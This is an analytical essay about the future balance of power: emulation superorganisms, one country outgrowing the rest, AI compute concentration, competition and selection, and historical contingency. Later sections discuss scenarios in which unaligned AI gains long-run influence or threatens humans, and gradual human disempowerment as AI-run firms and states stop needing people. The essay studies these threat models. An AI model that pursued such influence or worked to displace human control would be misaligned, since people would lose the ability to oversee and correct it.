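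Competition could then drive those emulations out. Employers would make more copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. If ordinary emulations earned $1 an hour and spent it all on hardware, a superorganism that produced 20% more could bid the hardware price up to $1.20 an hour, and the others could no longer afford to run. In war, a group that could replace its dead from saved copies might accept losing 90% of its members to destroy a rival. Shulman adds that superorganisms could staff armies, police forces and treaty inspections with copies, and replace each copy before its loyalties changed. Several superorganisms might therefore trust one another enough to form a singleton. A talk he gave the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent software in general. The extension matters because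 companies already run many copies of each AI model, while nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that successful organisms and organisations share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones. A brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more unified than a nation, which suggests that keeping values aligned gets harder as scale increases. A single template would be worse at most jobs than copies that had each adapted to one job, and what those copies learn may be hard to merge. Contracts could achieve most of the same gains, since an emulation could agree before being copied that it would end when it no longer earned enough to support itself.

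Hanson seems right that the advantages Shulman describes point to larger organisations rather than a single worldwide one. But he also expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He therefore disagrees with Shulman mostly about the number of players, and he expects far fewer kinds of worker than today's economy has.

States and companies could also remain the major players while AI took over most of their work. This would require the least change, because they already have territory, money and legal authority. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* suggests that competition between "superminds", groups of people augmented by institutions and AI, will shape future progress. It describes a research programme rather than a tested forecast, but the idea fits the present better than the alternatives do. These players might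 still become different in kind while keeping their old names. A government whose soldiers and officials were all software would no longer need the cooperation of many people, and could behave quite unlike any government so far.

The last candidate is the whole network of people and machines. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treats global society as a living system because it produces its own components, with people and tools making more people and tools. Markets help regulate it, and computer networks increasingly act as its nervous system. He expects more international mergers and global institutions, but also weaker hierarchies and more individual freedom. He compares humanity to a sponge, whose cells can survive alone, rather than to an ant colony. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* adds that no person, organisation or machine controls the network.

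This makes it doubtful that the network is a player. World trade brings together parts from dozens of countries to make a phone, but it cannot decide to end an arms race. Bostrom would count the network as a singleton only if it could solve such problems. Otherwise it is the setting in which other players compete.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He argues that AGI would let people turn output into more labour, by building more computers and robots, and that this labour would produce still more output. Growth might then accelerate, although he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much. He illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic equation:

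Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. This is the growth equation of the previous section with φ = 2, so an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts with an output of 60 and initially grows at 3% a year, while another starts with 40 and initially grows at 2%. If they don't trade or share ideas, they develop as follows.

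| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The lead builds slowly, then becomes overwhelming within a few years. By year 30, the larger economy is doubling in under two years, and soon afterwards in a few months. The argument therefore depends on growth far faster than any country has ever had.

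Because other countries can trade with one another, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to pull ahead of the rest. If the United States had 25% and everyone else traded freely, the others would together be the larger economy and would pull ahead instead. Davidson thinks that leading in AI could give the United States a majority. Britain's share grew eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would raise the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, but one with a clear majority could gradually cut its trade ties, or threaten to do so to bargain for better terms.

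He finds it harder to answer the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, for example by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

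In a small extension of the model, copying makes it much harder for the larger economy to dominate. Suppose each economy's growth rate is k times the sum of its own output and a fraction d of the other's, where d represents copying. To reach 99% of total output, the larger economy must grow about 200-fold if d is 0, about 110,000-fold if d is 0.5, and more than 10²⁷-fold if d is 0.9. If d is 1, the shares never change. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so capturing all of it might raise output about a billionfold. If d were 0.9, the leader would probably be using all of the sun's energy long before it reached 99% of the total.

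Nobody knows what d would be after AGI. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems rather than people held the important knowledge. Even a small nation could then pull ahead if it had a large head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument addresses theft but not the knowledge that spreads through sales, and a small nation would presumably need sales to pay for its chips and materials.

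Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states. Members might hesitate because a majority of them could later outgrow the minority in the same way, but he expects a shared ideology to reduce this fear. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials.

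A single company would have a harder task. Davidson imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before it loses a monopoly on advanced AI. If this capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, as he had earlier estimated for the period just after AGI, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, but he still thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed.

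### Would states unite?

The number of major players could also fall by agreement. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that prominent theories of international relations predict institutions strong enough to settle disputes between states, promote cooperation and make war much less likely. These institutions might take the form of a single world state or a close union of states, like a global European Union.

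They find a route to it in each of three schools. Realists hold that states seek security above all, because no authority stands over them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had made this arrangement too dangerous to last. James Burnham expected either a world empire or the destruction of civilisation. More recently, Daniel Deudney proposed a system in which no state could use nuclear weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. Constructivists, who stress ideas and identity, include Alexander Wendt. He argues that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, that only a world state could guarantee this recognition, and that one will therefore inevitably form, perhaps within 200 years. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to strengthen one another. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

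These are particular thinkers within each school, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between whole schools would be. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, rejects the conclusion. He says that international institutions serve the interests of powerful states, so other states will not give up their independence to them, and that oceans make it too difficult for one state to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, nuclear-powered fleets and cyberattacks have made distance less important. They leave the objection about institutions to others, although it is more serious because the argument relies mostly on peaceful integration. Fifty years of growing trade is also a short record for predicting the next few centuries. If the outcome were a union, the world might still contain almost 200 states, with much less war but nearly as many players as now.

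### How concentrated AI is now

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about another 3% of the world total, with a wide margin of error.

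The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents: OpenAI 1.7, Google DeepMind 1.6, Anthropic 1.2, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 and SpaceXAI 0.6. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily, so either could have been ahead. Together, the five used about 6.1 million of the perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide.

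One way to compare such figures is to calculate the effective number of players:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one player's share of the total. Ten equal players give 10, and a near-monopoly gives a number close to 1. Epoch AI's figures for countries give at most 1.9. The five developers' shares of their combined use give 4.5, close to the maximum of 5. AI therefore looks like a contest between about two players if governments can direct the companies in their territory, and a more open contest if they can't. Either way, there are few kinds of player at the frontier, because all five developers are American companies or parts of them.

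The number of developers could fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a simplified example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their share would be 47% after three years and 84% after five. Once they had most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling only if the world built chips and data centres much faster, and annual spending on both is already approaching $1 trillion.

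Policy accounts for part of the gap between countries. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. American export controls restrict the improvements that Huawei most needs. A change in US policy could alter these numbers considerably, so present concentration is weak evidence that technology alone leaves few major players.

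### The case for more variety

Evolution could build minds only out of living cells, through a series of steps that each left an animal able to survive and breed. Engineers don't have these limits. They could vary a mind's speed, memory, senses and goals, or let several bodies share one set of memories, so the range of possible minds is much wider than what nature has produced. But engineers also copy what works, and most leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer. We can therefore infer little about how many kinds of mind will gain power from how many could exist.

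Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, expect a great variety of humans, machines and mixtures of the two, without fixed hierarchies such as nation states. These agents would form temporary coalitions around shared interests, as open-source programmers do. Veitas and Weinbaum argue that variety helps a society cope with unpredictable shocks, and that technology will bring such abundance that agents no longer need to compete for resources. The first argument is a good reason to want variety, but powerful actors may not preserve it for everyone else's benefit. The second conflicts with Shulman's point about copying. If minds can easily copy themselves, they can multiply until they use up any surplus, however large.

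Ecology offers better support for the view that many kinds will survive. When two species depend on exactly the same scarce resource, the more efficient one tends to displace the other, but species that use different resources can live side by side. Bacteria are still everywhere, including inside animals with brains. A small, cheap AI in a hearing aid and a giant one in a research institute likewise have little reason to compete, and Hanson's point about specialised copies suggests that there will be many such niches. This is a better reason to expect many kinds to survive than to expect many to be powerful, because a maker of hearing aids can thrive without having any influence over the course of civilisation.

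Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might spread power more directly. Epoch AI describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's models as not too far behind the best in quality, and the lag has generally been months. While this continues, a leader cannot keep a capability to itself for long. But the lag could matter more if progress accelerated, and a small organisation with an excellent model would still need computers to run many copies of it. Free models also increase the number of players faster than the number of kinds of player, because thousands of organisations may run the same few models.

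Distance sets a firmer limit on central control. Sending a message to Mars and getting a reply takes about 6 to 45 minutes, a delay that a government could manage. For the nearest star it takes more than eight years, which would feel like more than 8,000 years to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one. A distant colony would have to make most of its own decisions, and Bostrom says that a government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach. The colony's founders could still be copies of officials from home, chosen for their loyalty and periodically restored from saved versions. The colony would then be a separate player, but of the same kind as the government that sent it.

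## The case that competition will shape how people live and what they value

Competition could restrict what major players do even if many kinds of them survive. A practice that helps its adopters outgrow or defeat those who don't adopt it can spread even if almost everybody would prefer to live without it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

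Whether a future is evolutionary depends on what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that people in almost any future will probably find their world reasonable, because many things work better when those involved want them to be that way. If selection favoured workers who love long hours, their contentment would not show that anyone had chosen such a world. An evolutionary future need not be bad, since the definition doesn't depend on its value. A compromise that leaves every party partly dissatisfied doesn't count as an evolutionary future, and neither does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election.

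Assadi's main historical case is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities could support more people. When their growing populations led them to fight hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, nearly all hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. No Stone Age institution could have let the whole world decide whether to farm, let alone enforced the decision. If one band had refused to farm a valley, another group would probably have farmed it instead.

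Hunter-gatherers left no written records, as he concedes in the interview, so this account of their preferences is only plausible. It is also unclear what they would have chosen had they known about antibiotics as well as the plague. He therefore puts more weight on whether anyone was able to choose than on what they would have chosen, and farming is a strong example of a change that nobody was able to choose.

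Industry later transformed farming societies, so even a change this large may not be permanent. Assadi describes two ways a future change could be. If technology stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that level of technology could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what powerful actors value. If someone later got the chance to stop the competition and choose what came next, their choice would reflect the values that competition had favoured.

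### Three conditions that could prevent it

A world government, like the singleton of the previous section, could ban an advantageous practice everywhere, so that nobody gained by adopting it. But the government would have to last. Assadi points out that one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will support life. He also warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose its failures, which might be worse than the future it prevented.

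Strong coordination among many parties could achieve the same result without a central power. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored compliance themselves. On a larger scale, states agreed to restrict the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

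Agreement is harder when it changes the balance of power. Suppose two states agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. Dividing the land 60:40 would spare them both the fighting, but the stronger state could use its larger share to demand more later, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now. Assadi considers remedies such as deposits that a state forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or robots that rivals build together to enforce the treaty.

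The rivals would have to trust the robots' software. Programmers in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write code for a nuclear inspection that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads as real. A state could then get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its weapons. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed during an inspection, so an object with very little fissile material could pass. Better technology can help people cheat as well as verify compliance, so it is unclear whether agreements will become easier to keep.

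The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future. Before large ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers there from farming societies. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies beyond each other's influence. This would protect only a society that had survived until then with its values intact.

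Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound. With W for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage, it is

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C | no W) × P(no D | no W and no C)

If the probabilities were, for example, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, their product would be 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21%. These figures leave out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first. If there were a 10% chance of either happening, the bound would fall to about 19%.

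The 21% figure is a lower bound because a condition might hold and still not be used to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government, for example, could exist and permit the harmful practice. But the calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. If its probability in that case is only q, the 21% must be multiplied by q, so a q of 0.5 would reduce it to 10.5%.

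He concludes that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can be very confident that humanity will choose its future. Fairly modest beliefs can justify that confidence. Someone who gives each of the three conditions an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, on the chance that humanity won't choose its future. However, if the world had failed to form a government, agreement might well be difficult for other reasons too, so 80% could be too high for the later conditions.

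### How quickly selection works

The value of q depends on how strongly competition favours some ways of life over others. Suppose type A grows at a rate a per year and type B at a rate b. If s is the difference, a − b, then the ratio of their shares after t years is

R(t) = R(0) × e^(st)

Both types can be growing, and they never have to fight. A still takes over if s stays above zero for long enough.

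| Yearly advantage, s | From one in a million to half | From half to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 years | 4,600 years |
| 1% | 1,380 years | 460 years |
| 10% | 138 years | 46 years |

At 1% a year, the favoured type takes 690 years to go from one in a million to one in a thousand. An observer during those centuries could easily conclude that nothing was happening.

The formula requires the advantage to persist and to pass to descendants or imitators. If couples in a religious community have six children while their neighbours have two, but two thirds of the community's children leave and adopt the neighbours' habits, the community only replaces itself and loses its growth advantage. This is one reason to doubt the popular argument that groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, must eventually make up most of the population. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi calls the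 question open and recommends a research note that disputes the argument.

Modern societies also keep many practices that seem to disadvantage them. Assadi cites countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could help their economies. Many people choose to have few children or none. Some constitutions and religious customs have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive benefit. If competition were as powerful as the formula suggests, these practices should be disappearing.

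Some of these customs may be less wasteful than they look. In the interview, Assadi recounts a theory about caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. According to the theory, the caribou would have learned to avoid places the hunters preferred, and the bones prevented this by making the choice random. But it would be circular to assume that every lasting custom has a hidden benefit.

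He thinks a better explanation is that wealth has weakened competition for now. Output has recently grown much faster than population, so most people live far above subsistence and can hold beliefs and keep habits that do nothing to help them survive. Robin Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". An office worker can be wrong about foreign policy all his life without endangering himself, whereas a fisherman close to starving will not survive long if he is wrong about where the fish are.

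The dreamtime would end if population growth brought income per person back down to subsistence. Growth based on new technology must slow as technology nears its physical limits, and a population that kept growing would then catch up with output. The claim that technology-based growth must slow seems fairly secure over very long periods. Continued population growth is less certain for humans than for beings that can copy themselves, because human birth rates have fallen as people became richer.

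Rapid change may also protect practices that put groups at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi notes that selection has little time to act when the methods that win one war are out of date by the next. Suppose a trait gives an advantage of 1% a year for 50 years, and every 50 years a new technology makes it equally likely to help or hurt by that amount. After 1,400 years, the ratio between the shares of those with the trait and those without it will typically have changed by a factor of about 14, up or down. If the technology never changed, the factor would be more than a million.

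Rapid invention protects traits from selection only if their value depends on the technology of the day. A desire for more territory or more offspring might help under almost any technology. Its advantage would build up through all the changes, so selection for such traits could continue.

### Minds shaped by their work

Digital minds could bring competition back quickly, because their owners could copy and edit them. Assadi suggests that in an uncontrolled market, these minds might evolve to concentrate better and be more committed to their jobs. They might lose any traits that did not help, as whales lost their hind legs. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such a society, made up of emulated human brains that earn little more than they need to keep running.

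Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition between digital minds could eliminate music, humour and art. Humans may have evolved these partly as displays that are hard to fake, so that dancing well or speaking wittily is evidence of general health and intelligence. Digital minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting someone inspect their code or test a copy. Those that still spent time on music for its own sake would be at a disadvantage in the market. In Bostrom's most extreme case, minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them to compete.

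How fast this might happen depends on how often the minds make new copies. Suppose one version spends 10% of its time on music and another spends 1%. The two are equally good at their work and spend all their earnings on hardware for more copies. With each round of copying, the ratio of the second version to the first rises by about 10%. If the second version started as one in a million, it would make up half the population after about 145 rounds. That would take 145 years if a round lasted a year, or about 12 years if it lasted a month.

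The assumption that they are equally good at their work may be wrong. Human workers often do better after a rest, and a mind with wide interests might notice things that a narrower one would miss. If so, s could be close to zero or even favour the musicians. Nobody can measure this for minds that don't yet exist. A society could also regularly replace copies to stop their values from drifting, as Shulman's superorganisms would.

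Even if selection favours hard work, it may not determine how the work feels. Assadi mentions both more joy in work and more fear of doing it badly as traits that competition might favour. If the two motives produced equal output, competition would favour neither. It could then determine that most minds work nearly all the time without determining whether most minds are happy, which seems to matter much more.

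### Colonists selected for speed

Competition might be harder to avoid in space, where no existing power could police the frontier. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonies that each grow for a while and then launch "seeds" towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, the first to arrive can claim them. Colonists fall behind if they stop to enjoy what they have, so only those with the highest sustainable average speed tend to stay near the leading edge.

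A small difference in speed is enough to decide which group of colonists reaches new stars first. A group that averages 50% of the speed of light takes 2,000 years to travel 1,000 light years, while a group that averages 51% takes 1,961 years. The faster group arrives 39 years earlier, and its lead grows with distance. Hanson argues that selection lets us predict how colonists at the frontier will behave, such as how long they stay at each star and how many seeds they launch, without knowing what their ancestors wanted.

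His argument relies on many generations of colonists. *Space races* contrasts his model, in which colonists settle nearby stars and then set out again, with one in which they travel very long distances at each step. Crossing 100,000 light years in steps of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations. If selection gave one type an advantage of 1% per generation, that type could grow from one in a million colonists at the leading edge to half of them in about 1,380 generations. A civilisation that sent probes directly to distant targets might need only two or three generations, leaving selection very little time to change the travellers.

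The civilisation could also agree on rules before anyone left. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants, from those who strip their surroundings as fast as possible to those who disturb them little, depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Selection at the frontier also has little bearing on the region behind it, where slower colonists could live as they liked around the stars they already held, provided that they could defend them.

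### Could different goals compete equally well?

Colonists who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people could travel just as fast as those who wanted only to make copies of themselves, though the two groups would act differently after the race. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), generalises this idea. Suppose an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with what humans want, has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or energy, which its owners can later use for whatever they value.

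Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Christiano draws on an argument by Jessica Taylor that divides the humans into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. All 100 competitors are then in the same position, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the total, which leaves humans with 99%. In the selection formula, s is zero and everyone keeps their initial share.

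Under this assumption, people keep their ultimate goals, but competition still shapes how they live in the meantime. Anyone who wants to keep their share has to act like the most effective competitor for as long as the competition lasts. A group that values art might have to put off nearly all of it until it was safe from rivals. Assadi considers groups that compete hard at first and turn to their own values once defence is strong enough. If defence never becomes strong enough, these groups will never act on the values they preserved.

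Few people are so patient. Christiano accepts that unaligned AI would gain an advantage if it cared more about the distant future, but thinks it would gain this advantage only once. Suppose an AI began with 1% of all resources and people devoted only a third of theirs to the long run. People would then have 33% working towards the long run against the AI's 1%, and could still expect about 97% of long-run influence. A disadvantage that recurs every year is far more serious. If human groups grew 1% a year more slowly because they kept spending on other things, the AI would catch up with them after about 460 years.

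In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. He adds that an AI that follows its owner's wishes will also act on the owner's mistakes, which a rival AI could exploit. Christiano replies that he has in mind broad instructions, such as making money for the owner and keeping the owner in control of it, interpreted as the owner would want after reflection. The AI would work out the details. Dai thinks this stretches the idea of a short-term preference, since Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower instructions. They disagree about whether an AI can stay under the control of someone far less capable and still compete with one that nobody controls.

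Humans have other handicaps that no strategy can remove. They need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI that needed none of these could threaten to destroy them. Christiano is particularly worried that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This would reduce the human share more than staying out of the competition would, because those resources would then serve the AI's goals.

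### Losing influence gradually

People could hand over their resources through many small decisions, each of them reasonable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future in this way without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do because people influence them. People do this openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems need their labour and thought. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.

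People get most of their income from work, and businesses produce what people can pay for. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, a firm that kept human staff, or made its AI wait for a manager's approval, would lose business to firms that didn't. If firms run by AI outgrew the others by 20% a year, they would rise from 1% of the economy to half in 23 years, and to 99% in another 23. This could happen even if no manager wanted it, and a manager who resisted alone would mainly harm their own firm.

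Culture has so far depended on human minds to create and pass on ideas. AI could come to produce most of what people read and watch, and might spread whatever holds their attention rather than what is good for them. A government staffed by software, like the one imagined in the previous section, would not need citizens as soldiers or officials. If it could also tax AI companies instead of people, it would have less reason to care what its citizens thought, even if it still held elections.

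Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on people can use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws can make them richer. AI-made media can persuade voters to accept both. This makes it harder to rely on one system to correct another, as when voters use the state to restrain business.

Disempowerment can be relative, when people's share of income shrinks, or absolute, when they can no longer meet their needs. If human incomes doubled while the world economy grew a hundredfold, people who began with 60% of total income would end up with 1.2%, yet be richer than before. Their position could still become dangerous, because food needs land and energy, and AI-run companies with nearly all the money could outbid people for both. If prices rose faster than human incomes, people might eventually be unable to afford what they need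 to live.

The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that human influence could survive the end of human work, because people who own shares in AI-run firms lose nothing when those firms displace the ones that employ humans. But shares are unequally distributed, and many people own none. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop doing so. Human influence would therefore depend largely on whether people could keep their legal rights after losing the bargaining power that helped them win those rights.

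Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for treating technology as if it developed by its own logic while society merely reacted. He argues that these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. They depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technological changes provoked plenty of conflict. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the belief that AI is about to take over could cause a political upheaval long before AI could. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

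This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or that everyone would accept it. It is weaker evidence that people would keep their influence, because Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and fear can also lead rival states to build AI faster. A country whose voters forced it to keep humans in charge might fall behind one that did not. The voters' victory would last only if it spread to the country's rivals or was secure against them, so it would still require one of Assadi's three conditions. People would also have much less bargaining power if they waited until machines did most of the work, because a strike can stop a factory only while the factory needs workers.

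## The case that early choices will have lasting effects

If people lose bargaining power as machines take over their work, what they do before then could matter more than anything they do afterwards. For this to be true, events in the near future must be able to go more than one way, and their effects must last. The philosopher William MacAskill includes both conditions in a formula in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* explains that he multiplies an outcome's significance (its average value while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have been absent otherwise). If any of the three is close to zero, bringing about the outcome has little long-term value.

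### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Researchers can run something close to Gould's thought experiment with bacteria, which they can freeze, revive years later and let evolve again from the same point. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it multiplies a hundredfold over six or seven generations. They freeze a sample every 500 generations.

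The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. This inability helps define the species. In most respects, the twelve populations evolved alike. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor over 50,000 generations, while a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent.

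In January 2003, one flask of bacteria turned cloudy. Researchers suspected contamination, so they discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Three weeks later it turned cloudy again, because some of the bacteria had evolved the ability to eat citrate by about generation 31,500 and their descendants were multiplying.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for why only one population had evolved to use citrate. The necessary mutation might be so rare that it had happened in one population by luck. Bacteria from any point in that population's past should then be equally likely to produce it. Or an earlier mutation might have made citrate use more likely to evolve, in which case only later bacteria should produce citrate users at a noticeable rate.

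Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from 12 points in the population's history and let them evolve again. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that they tested 40 trillion cells and found only a handful of new citrate users, mostly from generation 27,000 or later. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. If each cell had a one in three trillion chance of evolving citrate use, the ancestral cells alone would have produced at least one citrate user about 94% of the time. Later bacteria produced significantly more, so Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had occurred by generation 20,000.

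*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces the innovation to a duplicated stretch of DNA that switched on a previously silent gene for importing citrate. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that citrate users and non-users lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that the other eleven populations still had no citrate users after 30 years.

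Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the result shows contingency. Their laboratory had earlier obtained bacteria that use citrate much faster by selecting for them directly. Both findings can be right, because the environments differed. The trait seems to depend on events thousands of generations earlier in flasks that receive fresh glucose every day, but it may be almost inevitable where there is little to eat besides citrate. The influence of an early accident can therefore depend on how strongly the environment rewards one outcome.

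Accidents can also determine which regularities apply. Blount describes how sticklebacks in Canadian lakes repeatedly split into a bottom-feeding form and an open-water form, but only in lakes that the sea had flooded a second time, 1,500–2,000 years after the first flood. The split was predictable once the second flood had happened, but the flood itself had nothing to do with the fish.

### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

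Experiments on bacteria can't establish whether human values depend on accidents. MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). People often take him to mean that industrialisation had made slavery unprofitable and that abolition merely ended an institution that was already dying out. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), and few historians of British abolition now accept the economic explanation. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. MacAskill agrees, and relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006).

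In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that the British campaign against the slave trade began when the trade was flourishing. Many people already thought slavery was wrong, but few did anything about it, much as many people today feel uneasy about eating meat but still eat it. The American Revolution changed this by dividing the political elite. Americans blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so a subject that most had preferred to avoid became useful in an argument. The Quakers had no fixed theology and tolerated dissenters, which made it easier for opponents of slavery to gain influence among them. Quakers then provided much of the campaign's organisation.

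Campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was powerful enough to press other countries to follow. Brown thinks that slavery could otherwise have lasted well into the twentieth century. He even says that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. This is too strong, because Haiti's revolution had ended slavery there before Britain abolished even the trade. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* makes a related criticism of MacAskill, who credits moral change and says little about revolts, wars and payments to slave owners.

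If rebels and armies mattered more than campaigners, abolition could still have been contingent, since revolts and wars could also have ended differently. But if many separate causes favoured abolition, it would have been less dependent on any one of them. For example, if each of four independent movements had a 40% chance of ending slavery within a century, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%.

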